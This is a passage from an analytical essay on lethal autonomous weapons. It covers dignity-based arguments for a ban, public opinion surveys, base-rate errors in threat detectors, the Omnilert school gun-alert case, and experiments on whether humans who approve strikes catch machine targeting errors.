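The reply works for the valley but is weaker for a fenced headquarters that holds only fighters, because a drone there would have little left to classify. The ICRC's ban would forbid the drone but allow an artillery barrage that might kill more people. It would also allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank with its crew inside, even though no human has judged the crew individually. This is consistent for the ICRC, because a tank's legal status is stable, but awkward for anyone who objects to machines choosing who dies. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* fits the dignity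 argument better, because it would restrict full autonomy in lethal weapons but allow it in some defensive weapons used against objects.

Sparrow finally appeals to custom. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for the enemy's humanity. Sparrow argues that most people already feel the same way about sending a robot to kill, and that states should write this feeling into law.

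Other writers doubt that dignity is a strong enough basis for a ban. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, objects that merely asserting a threat to dignity assumes what needs to be proved, and asks for independent evidence. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether such weapons could meet a standard of basic respect under some conditions. Amanda Sharkey supports a ban, but she finds that "dignity" has several meanings and that other weapons offend it too. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons to use several kinds of argument rather than dignity alone.

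### What people in nine countries think

Researchers can at least collect evidence relevant to Sparrow's appeal to custom. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 9,000 adults online between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 each from China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each group the AI had progressively more autonomy. The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries.

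| Use of AI | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
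| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the other uses, and rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. But that system's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK.

The same respondents endorsed the principle behind a ban much more firmly. Their average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.13 out of 7 in the UK, 6.05 in the US and 5.71 in Taiwan. Many people must therefore have accepted the principle and still found a system that breaks it fairly appropriate. Many also seem to have been unsure about the system, since only 767 of the 1,000 UK respondents rated it, while 934 gave an opinion on the principle.

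Jungherr and colleagues also found that, across all six uses, the best predictor of people's ratings was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by willingness to use military force. Opposition in principle to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the overall score. It did lower ratings of the autonomous lethal system, but even there, belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor.

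These results support Sparrow less than he needs, because custom condemns the mutilation of corpses far more clearly. But they do not refute him, because the question described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", and some respondents may have pictured it shooting at tanks. Respondents were not asked about a machine that selects individual people, with or without supervision. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and other countries with recent experience of war or large programmes of their own.

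### Public conscience and the law

Supporters of a ban have a legal reason to care about public attitudes. Under the Martens clause, which states first adopted in 1899 and repeated in Additional Protocol I, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful or only helps them interpret other rules. The ICRC left the clause out of its legal analysis of autonomous weapons.

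A survey cannot settle that dispute, because customary law develops from what states do and accept as binding, not from individuals' answers to an online questionnaire. Nor can a poll remove existing protection, so shooting prisoners would still be a war crime even if a majority approved of it. Public opinion can give governments a reason to negotiate a new rule, but anyone who uses this survey as evidence of the public conscience has to count the Taiwanese answers as well as the British ones.

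Statements by religious leaders may be another sign of it. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His remarks support the case for human control more than the case for a ban, since a guard who watches a sentry gun and can switch it off is arguably overseeing it.

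### Which equipment a ban would cover

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out weapons that only lock on to a target somebody has already defined, so the ban would still allow a SMASH sight. It also leaves out decision-support software, including a helmet display that marks threats. If the display marked the herder and the soldier shot him after a glance, the ban would not have protected him.

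A sentry gun that fires at people by itself would be illegal, but it would be legal if an operator ordered each burst. Because the ICRC's paragraph covers weapons "designed or used" in the forbidden way, a unit could not buy a gun for shooting down drones and then set it to fire at people unprompted. A drone sent to look for armed men would also fall under the ban. A drone sent against six men whom a soldier has been watching probably would not, as long as it kept track of them. If it lost them in a wood and searched for anyone who looked similar, it would again be matching people to a profile.

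Read literally, the paragraph would also cover anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons. The paragraph's wording follows the 1997 treaty that bans them. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, so they would have another reason to object unless the new definition excluded mines. The treaty is a useful precedent because it bans mines that people set off but not mines designed for vehicles. But states adopted it because mines kill indiscriminately, so it supports the ICRC's argument about risk better than its argument about dignity.

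The ban is hardest to apply to the gun that fires on a soldier's brain signal. In Mode A she decides to shoot, so the ban would not apply. In Mode B her brain recognises the target unconsciously, so a government could argue that a person selected it and the weapon is not autonomous. Asaro's definition would cover Mode B because it includes any system that can start lethal force without a human's "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision". The ICRC's definition refers only to human intervention and does not specify whether an unconscious reaction counts. States would have to include the word "conscious" in the treaty to be sure of covering Mode B.

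## How often a threat detector would be wrong

Arkin predicts that robots would shoot fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. The ICRC thinks that weapons that select people as targets would run a significant risk of attacking protected people. A company selling threat-detection software might try to settle the matter by showing that its product is "99 percent accurate". But a commander could not work out from that figure how many of the alarms pointed at civilians without also knowing how many civilians the software would examine.

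### From accuracy to false alarms

A detector's hit rate is the share of real threats that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless people that it flags. The base rate is the share of real threats among all the people examined, and it depends on the place, not the detector.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper on why surveillance systems flag so many innocent people, combines these quantities using Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory. If p is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

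chance that a flagged person is a real threat = (h × p) ÷ [(h × p) + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose a drone examines 10,000 people in a valley, and ten of them are fighters. Its software correctly flags 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilians. On average, it flags 9.5 fighters and about 100 of the 9,990 civilians. About 91 percent of the people it flags are therefore civilians, even though it classifies about 99 percent of people correctly. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the software would flag only about ten civilians, but they would still be roughly half of the people flagged.

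Many people get such problems wrong because they overlook how rare the real cases are. In a medical version quoted in *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2 percent chance of having the disease. People make this mistake less often when they count people instead of multiplying percentages, as in the valley example.

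A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent may be hard to reach. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) of the US Army Research Laboratory looked at software that searches computer networks for intruders, which are also rare among harmless events. Most machine-learning detectors raised a false alarm on about 1 percent of harmless events, and only rare exceptions managed 0.1 percent. Recognising people in video is a different task, so these rates do not carry over to a drone. Engineers can require more evidence before an alarm, such as a rifle, a radio and movement with other armed men. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* shows that false alarms then fall quickly, but that beyond some point the detector also misses real targets, which offsets part of the gain.

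The table keeps the hit rate at 95 percent and gives the share of alarms that would be false.

| Real threats among the people examined | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 0.1% |

The same software could serve a soldier well when she points it at a house from which several men have just fired, but badly in a market. A test in one place is therefore a poor guide to how the software would do in the other, and an army that wanted a good result could get one by testing where most people were fighters.

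An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 100 of the valley's civilians are herders who carry rifles, and that the software flags everyone with a rifle and nobody else. Its false-alarm rate is still 1 percent, as in the example, but it wrongly flags every armed herder and no other civilians. The man on the hillside is therefore certain to set off the alarm.

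Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate should also state whether it is per picture or per person. A camera may take several pictures of each person every second, so a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per picture is much worse than a 1 percent chance per person. If the errors were independent, half of all civilians would set off the alarm within 69 pictures. The true share would be lower because successive pictures of the same person are very similar.

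### When an alarm would justify a shot

A soldier may shoot a civilian if she acts on an alarm, or let a fighter go if she ignores it. Decision theorists compare the expected harm of each mistake. On this approach, she should fire only if the chance that the man is a fighter, multiplied by the harm of letting a fighter go, is greater than the chance that he is a civilian, multiplied by the harm of shooting one.

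Those chances depend on the base rate and on the strength of the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures that strength: it is how many times more often the evidence turns up with fighters than with civilians. An alarm in the valley has a likelihood ratio of 95, because the software flags 95 percent of fighters and 1 percent of civilians. Before the alarm, the odds that a given man is a fighter are p to 1 − p, and the alarm multiplies them by 95. Rearranging the comparison of costs gives the rule:

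fire only if the likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the valley, (1 − p) ÷ p is 999. If the soldier thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, she needs evidence that is at least 999 times as common among fighters as among civilians, and the alarm is far weaker than that. If she thinks killing a civilian is ten times worse than letting a fighter go, the evidence must be at least 9,990 times as common among fighters.

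An army could reach the opposite conclusion with the same software. If it considered a missed fighter 20 times worse than a dead civilian, the required ratio would drop to about 50. Every alarm would then justify a shot, and its soldiers would kill about ten civilians for each fighter. The mathematics is equally valid in both cases, which differ only in the moral judgement about how many civilian deaths are worth accepting to stop one fighter.

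In a weapon that fires by itself, people make that judgement when they design or configure it. They may see it as a technical choice of a confidence threshold. But if they set the weapon to fire whenever the probability that a man is a fighter exceeds 90 percent, they have treated one dead civilian as being as bad as nine escaped fighters. If they set the threshold at 50 percent, they have treated one dead civilian as being as bad as one escaped fighter.

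A simple video game illustrates such a choice. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) showed players pictures of men who held either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and had them press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for sparing an armed one. The psychologists made this last penalty the largest because they reasoned that police officers most fear missing a gunman, who might kill them. Half of the men were armed. Under these rules, a player who wanted the most points should have shot whenever the chance of a gun was above one in three. The psychologists acknowledged in a footnote that their points created a bias towards shooting.

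A miss is also much worse when the fighter faces a soldier than when he faces a drone. This is the part of Arkin's argument that the rule supports.

The rule needs accurate inputs, and the base rate is usually a guess. A commander who believes that half the men in the valley are fighters would put (1 − p) ÷ p at 1, and an alarm would then justify a shot under the rule even if she counted a civilian's death as 90 times worse than a miss. If her estimate is too high, she will kill many civilians while following the rule exactly. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Another minute of watching might reveal the goats, and getting better evidence often helps more than deciding carefully on poor evidence. Humanitarian law limits the cost ratio an army may choose, because soldiers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

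### DARPA's test of a threat detector

The best-known test of a military threat detector, DARPA's trial of CT2WS, is more than a decade old. CT2WS was a prototype that paired software with a soldier in an EEG cap. According to *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection*, soldiers using existing equipment such as binoculars and portable radars missed at least 47 percent of threats. The full CT2WS kit identified 91 percent, and all of them when a commercial radar was added.

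DARPA reported that false alarms fell from 810 an hour with the software alone to five "out of a total of 2,304 target events per hour". The term "target events" is ambiguous. Engadget read the figures as 810 false alarms among 2,304 threat events. The 2,304 may count everything the system examined, most of it harmless. It may instead count real targets, but then one would have appeared about every 1.6 seconds, far more often than any patrol would meet them.

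The share of alarms that are false depends on how often real threats appear. If 2,304 real targets appeared each hour, the kit would flag about 2,100 of them and raise five false alarms, so nearly every alarm would be genuine. If only one real threat appeared each hour and the rate of false alarms stayed the same, the kit would give an average of 0.91 true alarms and five false ones an hour, so about 85 percent of alarms would be false. With the software alone, without the soldier's help, more than 99 percent would be false. At ten real threats an hour, about a third of alarms would be false with the soldier's help.

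Five false alarms an hour is a good result for a device that only prompts a soldier to look again, since she loses a few seconds each time. A gun that fired on the same signal would shoot five times an hour at a branch, a bird or a passer-by. A low false-alarm rate in a warning system is therefore weak evidence that the same system could safely control a weapon, as it would in Koecke's Mode B.

DARPA's announcement does not include a recognition rate for the software alone, so readers cannot tell whether the soldier's brain responses also discarded some real threats along with the 805 false alarms. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2012, so these figures are not a reliable estimate of how a current system would perform.

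### A gun detector in Maryland schools

Civilian gun detectors have much the same problem, and there is a record of one in daily use. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's staff review what it flags and forward some of the images to the customer. Baltimore County, Maryland, began using the software in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its public schools by the following spring.

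On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating Doritos. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), an alert about a possible gun went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

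The four students sued the county, school officials, police officers and Omnilert in November 2026. Their complaint, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), states that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four. They found no weapon. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem."

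The Banner reports that the state's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket with an object extending slightly past his fingers. The company also blamed the lighting on his bag of crisps. The inspector general's account differs from the famous version of the story, in which a computer mistook the bag for a gun. The inspector general found no sign of racial bias in the software, but Allen's grandfather disputes that finding.

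The software raised the false alarm, which 15 people received, but humans had corrected it 17 minutes before the police arrived. The principal had missed the cancellation, and the inspector general found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could easily overlook it. A false alarm from a military detector can also go on causing harm after somebody has identified it as false, especially if it has reached many people.

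The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99 percent of the county's alerts were false. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the official findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects its software first flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required a call to the police. Some of the other alerts involved replica guns or objects worth checking, so not all of them were mistakes. Together, the two percentages suggest that fewer than four in every 10,000 objects the software flagged required a call to the police.

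This roughly matches the arithmetic. The district has about 110,000 pupils who carry phones, umbrellas and instruments past the cameras every day, and very few of them bring a gun, so even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alarms. The school system can tolerate the false alarms as long as each one leads only to someone looking at a picture.

According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun in Allen's hand at 90 percent. That score is accurate as a probability only if about nine in ten objects that receive it are guns. Fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts needed the police, so the scores cannot have been accurate in general unless nearly all the other alerts scored far lower. An army that built a 90 percent threshold into a weapon would have to check how often such scores were right among the people the weapon would be used around.

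Omnilert's software has also missed a gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old with a pistol killed a 16-year-old student and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville. The system was running, but the pistol was not visible to any camera using the software, the company confirmed to Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). A hit rate from a test with visible guns does not include such cases. Undark found only limited data on the use of these products, and little or no empirical evidence that any of them had prevented a shooting in a school or similar place.

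### What a correct detection leaves open

An enemy fighter has more reason to hide a weapon than a schoolboy does, and more practice at it. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) lists ways a fighter can pass for a civilian. He can go without a uniform, hide his weapons, travel with a child or feed false information into intelligence networks. Each would lower a detector's hit rate, and fighters who learned how a detector worked would use these methods more.

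Civilians with visible weapons cause the opposite problem. Suppose software could recognise rifles without error, and that ten fighters and 490 farmers and herders in the valley carry one. The software would flag 500 people, 98 percent of them civilians. A sharper camera would not help, because the software would already identify every rifle correctly. Under the decision rule, a rifle in this valley has a likelihood ratio of only about 20, since nearly 5 percent of civilians carry one too.

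More information can raise that ratio. A man who aims at the patrol, answers a radio call and moves in step with other armed men is more likely to be a fighter than one who merely owns a rifle. Software could combine such signs, perhaps better than a tired soldier could. But each sign is only indirect evidence of his intent. The man on the hillside aims his rifle and fires, so a model trained on fighters who do the same could reasonably flag him. His purpose would be clear only from the wolf, the goats or something he says.

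A detector may also be wrong about a fighter it classified correctly a minute earlier, if he has since been wounded or is trying to surrender. A man lying still next to a rifle may be dying or taking aim, and one who has dropped his weapon may be surrendering or reaching for another. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told reporters during the November 2026 talks that current technology does not understand such "contextual signals" as a human does. This was her professional judgement, not a test result, and better software might learn to recognise raised hands or a white cloth.

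A weapon with a surrender detector would also need a different threshold. If the detector misses a surrender, the weapon kills a protected person, whereas a false alarm only spares someone the army could lawfully have shot. A designer who took the law seriously would therefore make the weapon hold fire on even slight evidence of surrender. Enemies could exploit that by pretending to surrender, which is illegal, and commanders would then be tempted to raise the threshold.

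Soldiers also have trouble with these judgements. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a soldier who has good evidence that a man is a civilian but does not believe it, perhaps because she suspects that the enemy has faked the intelligence or that the man has a rifle under his jacket.

### How often people shoot the unarmed

Psychologists have measured how often people mistake a harmless object for a gun. Correll and colleagues first tested 40 students with a video game that gave them 850 milliseconds to respond to each picture. The students shot about 6 percent of the unarmed white men and 7 percent of the unarmed black men, and failed to shoot 2 to 4 percent of the armed men. In a second experiment with a shorter deadline, participants shot 12 percent of the unarmed white men and 16 percent of the unarmed black men. In a third, the rates were 2 to 3 percent.

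*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) explains why the deadline matters. In its model, a person gathers evidence for and against a gun until one side reaches a threshold. Someone in a hurry accepts a lower threshold, so she decides sooner, but random noise in the evidence misleads her more often. The model also allows her to start closer to "shoot" than to "don't shoot", so that she needs less evidence to shoot.

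Training may help. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) found that police officers were faster and more accurate at the game than members of the public. Both groups were quicker to make decisions that matched racial stereotypes, but only the public needed less evidence before shooting black men. But *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026), which tested 208 German officers and 237 civilians, found that both groups needed less evidence to report a weapon on a man who looked Arab than on a white man, and that the difference was similar in both groups. Error rates for unarmed Arab-looking and white men did not differ significantly, so the bias appeared mainly as fewer missed weapons on Arab-looking men.

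Players of a video game are in no danger and only have to look at the object. More realistic exercises have produced worse results. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2021) reported on 24 American soldiers and Marines who cleared a building with rifles that fired painful training rounds. Each met an armed attacker and two unarmed men, one aggressive and one passive. Both unarmed men obeyed every command. All 24 participants shot the attacker, but seven also shot at least one unarmed man. In total, they fired on unarmed men in eight of 48 encounters, a false-alarm rate of 17 percent.

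The same troops then went through close-combat training in which they shot at each other, and afterwards none fired on an unarmed man. The study had no control group, so the improvement may have come from practice with the drill. The sample was small, and one participant missed the second drill because of illness. But the result suggests that an army could reduce such errors with better training as well as with machines.

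Police officers in another realistic exercise did about as badly as the soldiers had at first. In *A Reasonable Officer*, an officer faced a person with a knife who was threatening self-harm. After the officer shot this person, a bystander quickly pulled out a phone, pointed it and announced that he was filming. Of about 122 officers, 25 shot the bystander. Officers with more training or longer service had higher odds of shooting the person with the knife while that person was threatening only self-harm, which the researchers counted as a mistake of judgement.

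These figures lend some support to Arkin's side. Software that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unarmed people would look far better than soldiers who shot 17 percent of them. Biggs and colleagues also cite evidence that anxious people are more inclined to shoot, and that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in the hands of others.

But the two rates describe different tasks. In the building, a third of the people were armed attackers, and each soldier judged only two unarmed men. A drone might judge 10,000 people in a morning. A soldier who makes one mistake in six encounters and confronts 12 unarmed people at gunpoint will shoot two of them. A weapon that fires on every alarm and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent will shoot 100 people in the valley. The weapon can be much more accurate about each person and still kill many more, unless its users restrict where it looks or require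 better evidence before it fires.

The experiments also leave out the hard cases on the hillside. In the video game, every man with a gun was by definition a threat, and none of the exercises included a herder with a rifle or a surrendering fighter. None tested software on the same scenes. A fair comparison would test soldiers and software on the same people, including realistic numbers of armed civilians and of wounded and surrendering fighters, and let both wait for a better view. The testers would need to publish the false-alarm rate for each of those groups, the number of people examined and the threshold they chose. A commander could then estimate how likely an alarm in her own valley was to be correct.

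## Whether a person who approves the shot catches the machine's errors

In Baltimore County, two school safety officials and a police representative needed about two minutes to cancel a false gun alert. An army that requires a person to approve each shot hopes that person will catch the software's errors too. But the officials were reviewing pictures in safety, and they weren't deciding whether to shoot the boy. Psychologists and political scientists have begun to test how people respond to a machine's advice on lethal force. In some experiments people usually deferred to bad advice, and in others they resisted advice they would have taken from a person.

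Automation bias is following a machine's advice when other information shows that it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. A soldier makes an error of commission if she shoots a herder because her display has marked him, and an error of omission if she overlooks a fighter because the display has not marked him. Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice that one would have accepted from a person. It can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after overriding a computer that had correct data on it.

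### An adviser that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and again with 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

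The robot had not analysed any pictures. It disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was correct, so its advice was right about half the time. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification 58 percent of the time and the online group 67 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72 percent before the advice to 54 percent after a disagreement, and the online group's fell from 65 to 41 percent.

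To encourage care, the experimenters showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Armies describe the person in the loop in much the same way, but the participants were not an effective check on the robot.

Participants who first answered "civilian" changed their minds less often than those who first answered "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to persuade to harm someone than to hold back, which would help protect a civilian whom the machine mistakes for an enemy.

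Much of the deference probably came from the task. Participants could not look at the symbol again once it had gone. On average they were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is fairly sensible to defer when you are unsure and believe your adviser remembers pictures better. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they recommend repeating such work with soldiers and police.

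Military cadets also gave way to advice they could not check. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answer. It then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect, so the bias was not specific to machines. The dilemma had no correct answer, and no group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again.

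### Skill at the task

A person can catch an error more easily if she can do the job herself. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones. After most answers, they received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, and they chose at random whether the advice was right.

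Reliance on the AI varied with people's knowledge of the technology and experience with it. After AI advice, those with the least background changed their answer in 20 percent of rounds, those with some background in 25 percent, and those with the most in 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge trust AI too much. The differences are modest, and the figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones.

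Many participants could barely do the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft, and guessing would have given 2.5. People at that level have little basis for judging whether a machine is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the comparison group. The researchers estimated that cadets switched to wrong AI advice 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent, counting only easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to settle the answer. The gap remained after they allowed for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

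Those percentages understate how often the advice changed a correct answer. They appear to cover every easy round with wrong advice, including rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no correct answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, about 11 percent of cadets and 35 percent of the public gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it.

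Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easy rounds with AI advice, and call this algorithm aversion. The same problem affects this figure much more. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, so the figure would mean that nearly everyone who received correct advice rejected it. It makes sense only if it includes people who already had the right answer and kept it, so it is poor evidence that the cadets distrusted the machine.

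The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters had described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other one, and the cadets had no record of its performance to go on. A soldier who trusts a display because its maker calls it "extensively tested" would also be relying on a description.

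Training may explain the cadets' advantage, as Kahn and colleagues suspect, but the experiment can't establish that. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

### Refusing strikes and refusing wrong strikes

The largest military experiment found resistance to the machine. *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from the system or from human officers, and the paper compares their decisions in the two cases.

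Participants approved more strikes when the information came from people than from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared in the second experiment, which gave participants more detail about the intelligence. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing. He adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

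The result counts against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. It does not show that they catch its mistakes, because the researchers measured how many strikes people approved, not whether they rejected the wrong ones. Someone who rejects one in five of a machine's proposals at random is averse to the algorithm, but the proposals she approves contain the same share of errors as the full set. It is also unclear whether explanations help people catch errors. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, explanations reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation. This would protect civilians if people used the extra detail to tell good targets from bad ones, but it would put civilians at greater risk if the detail only reassured people.

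### Labels on a video

The experiment closest to the situation of a soldier using a marked display comes from Australia. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues recruited 54 trainee officers for one round and 27 for another. Each trainee played a gunner who operated a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect comrades on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 filmed clips, a stranger appeared and eventually produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The trainee aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot. A third of the clips in the set carried a correct text label like those recognition software produces, a third carried a wrong one, and the rest had none.

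The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the first clips were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the second round. Correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The second round was too small to rule out an important effect. In one set of blurred clips, the researchers' statistical model estimated that 87 percent of trainees would decide correctly about a man with a rifle if the label was wrong, and 70 percent if there was no label. That 17-point gap would matter greatly in combat, but 27 people were too few to distinguish it from chance. It is also odd that trainees would do better with a wrong label than with none, which suggests that much of the gap was noise.

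The trainees often shot people who were holding an oddly shaped camera. When the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the model estimates that about two in three trainees fired at someone holding the camera in the clear clips, and four in five in the blurred ones. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot, but their percentages imply that about three in ten of the shots in the clear clips were at someone unarmed. Accurate labels did not measurably reduce these mistakes, so the software apparently did little to correct the trainees even when it was right.

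Trainees complained that the clips were slow and gave them no sense of urgency. Many also said they stopped trusting the software after its first wrong label. In a companion article, the Australian Army Research Centre points out that optimists and pessimists both assume soldiers will pay attention to such tools.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues report how often people changed their answers after the adviser disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn report how often they did so across all rounds with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed. The gap is much smaller when both studies are counted the second way. Holbrook's participants then changed their answers in about 30 percent of rounds in the laboratory and 35 percent online, compared with 23 percent in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey.

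The participants differed too. Only the aircraft test gave civilians and cadets the same task, and the cadets did better. Tossell's cadets, however, changed their minds as readily as many civilians, so military training does not protect people on every kind of question. Professional confidence can also lead to errors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people who made forecasts for a living relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. An experienced soldier might similarly dismiss a correct warning. Cadets are a poor guide to how experienced soldiers would behave, as only four of the 81 Australian trainees had combat experience.

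People relied less on the machine when they could see the target clearly. Most of Holbrook's participants, who had to rely on memory, deferred to the machine, while most of the Australian participants, who could see the person on the screen, trusted what they saw. With blurred clips, 45 percent said a wrong label had harmed their decision, compared with 34 percent with clear clips, although their shooting showed no significant effect.

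The advice in these experiments was also unrealistically bad. Where researchers scored it as right or wrong, it was wrong about half the time. People may stop listening to an adviser they notice is unreliable, so the experiments could underestimate how much soldiers would defer to good software. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a detector could therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

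How reliable the software seems will also depend on where a soldier uses it. In the valley, where most alarms are false, she would probably learn to ignore it. In a place where half the people were fighters, nearly every alarm would be correct, and she would learn to trust it. She might then keep trusting it in a market, where few people are fighters and many more of the alarms would be false.

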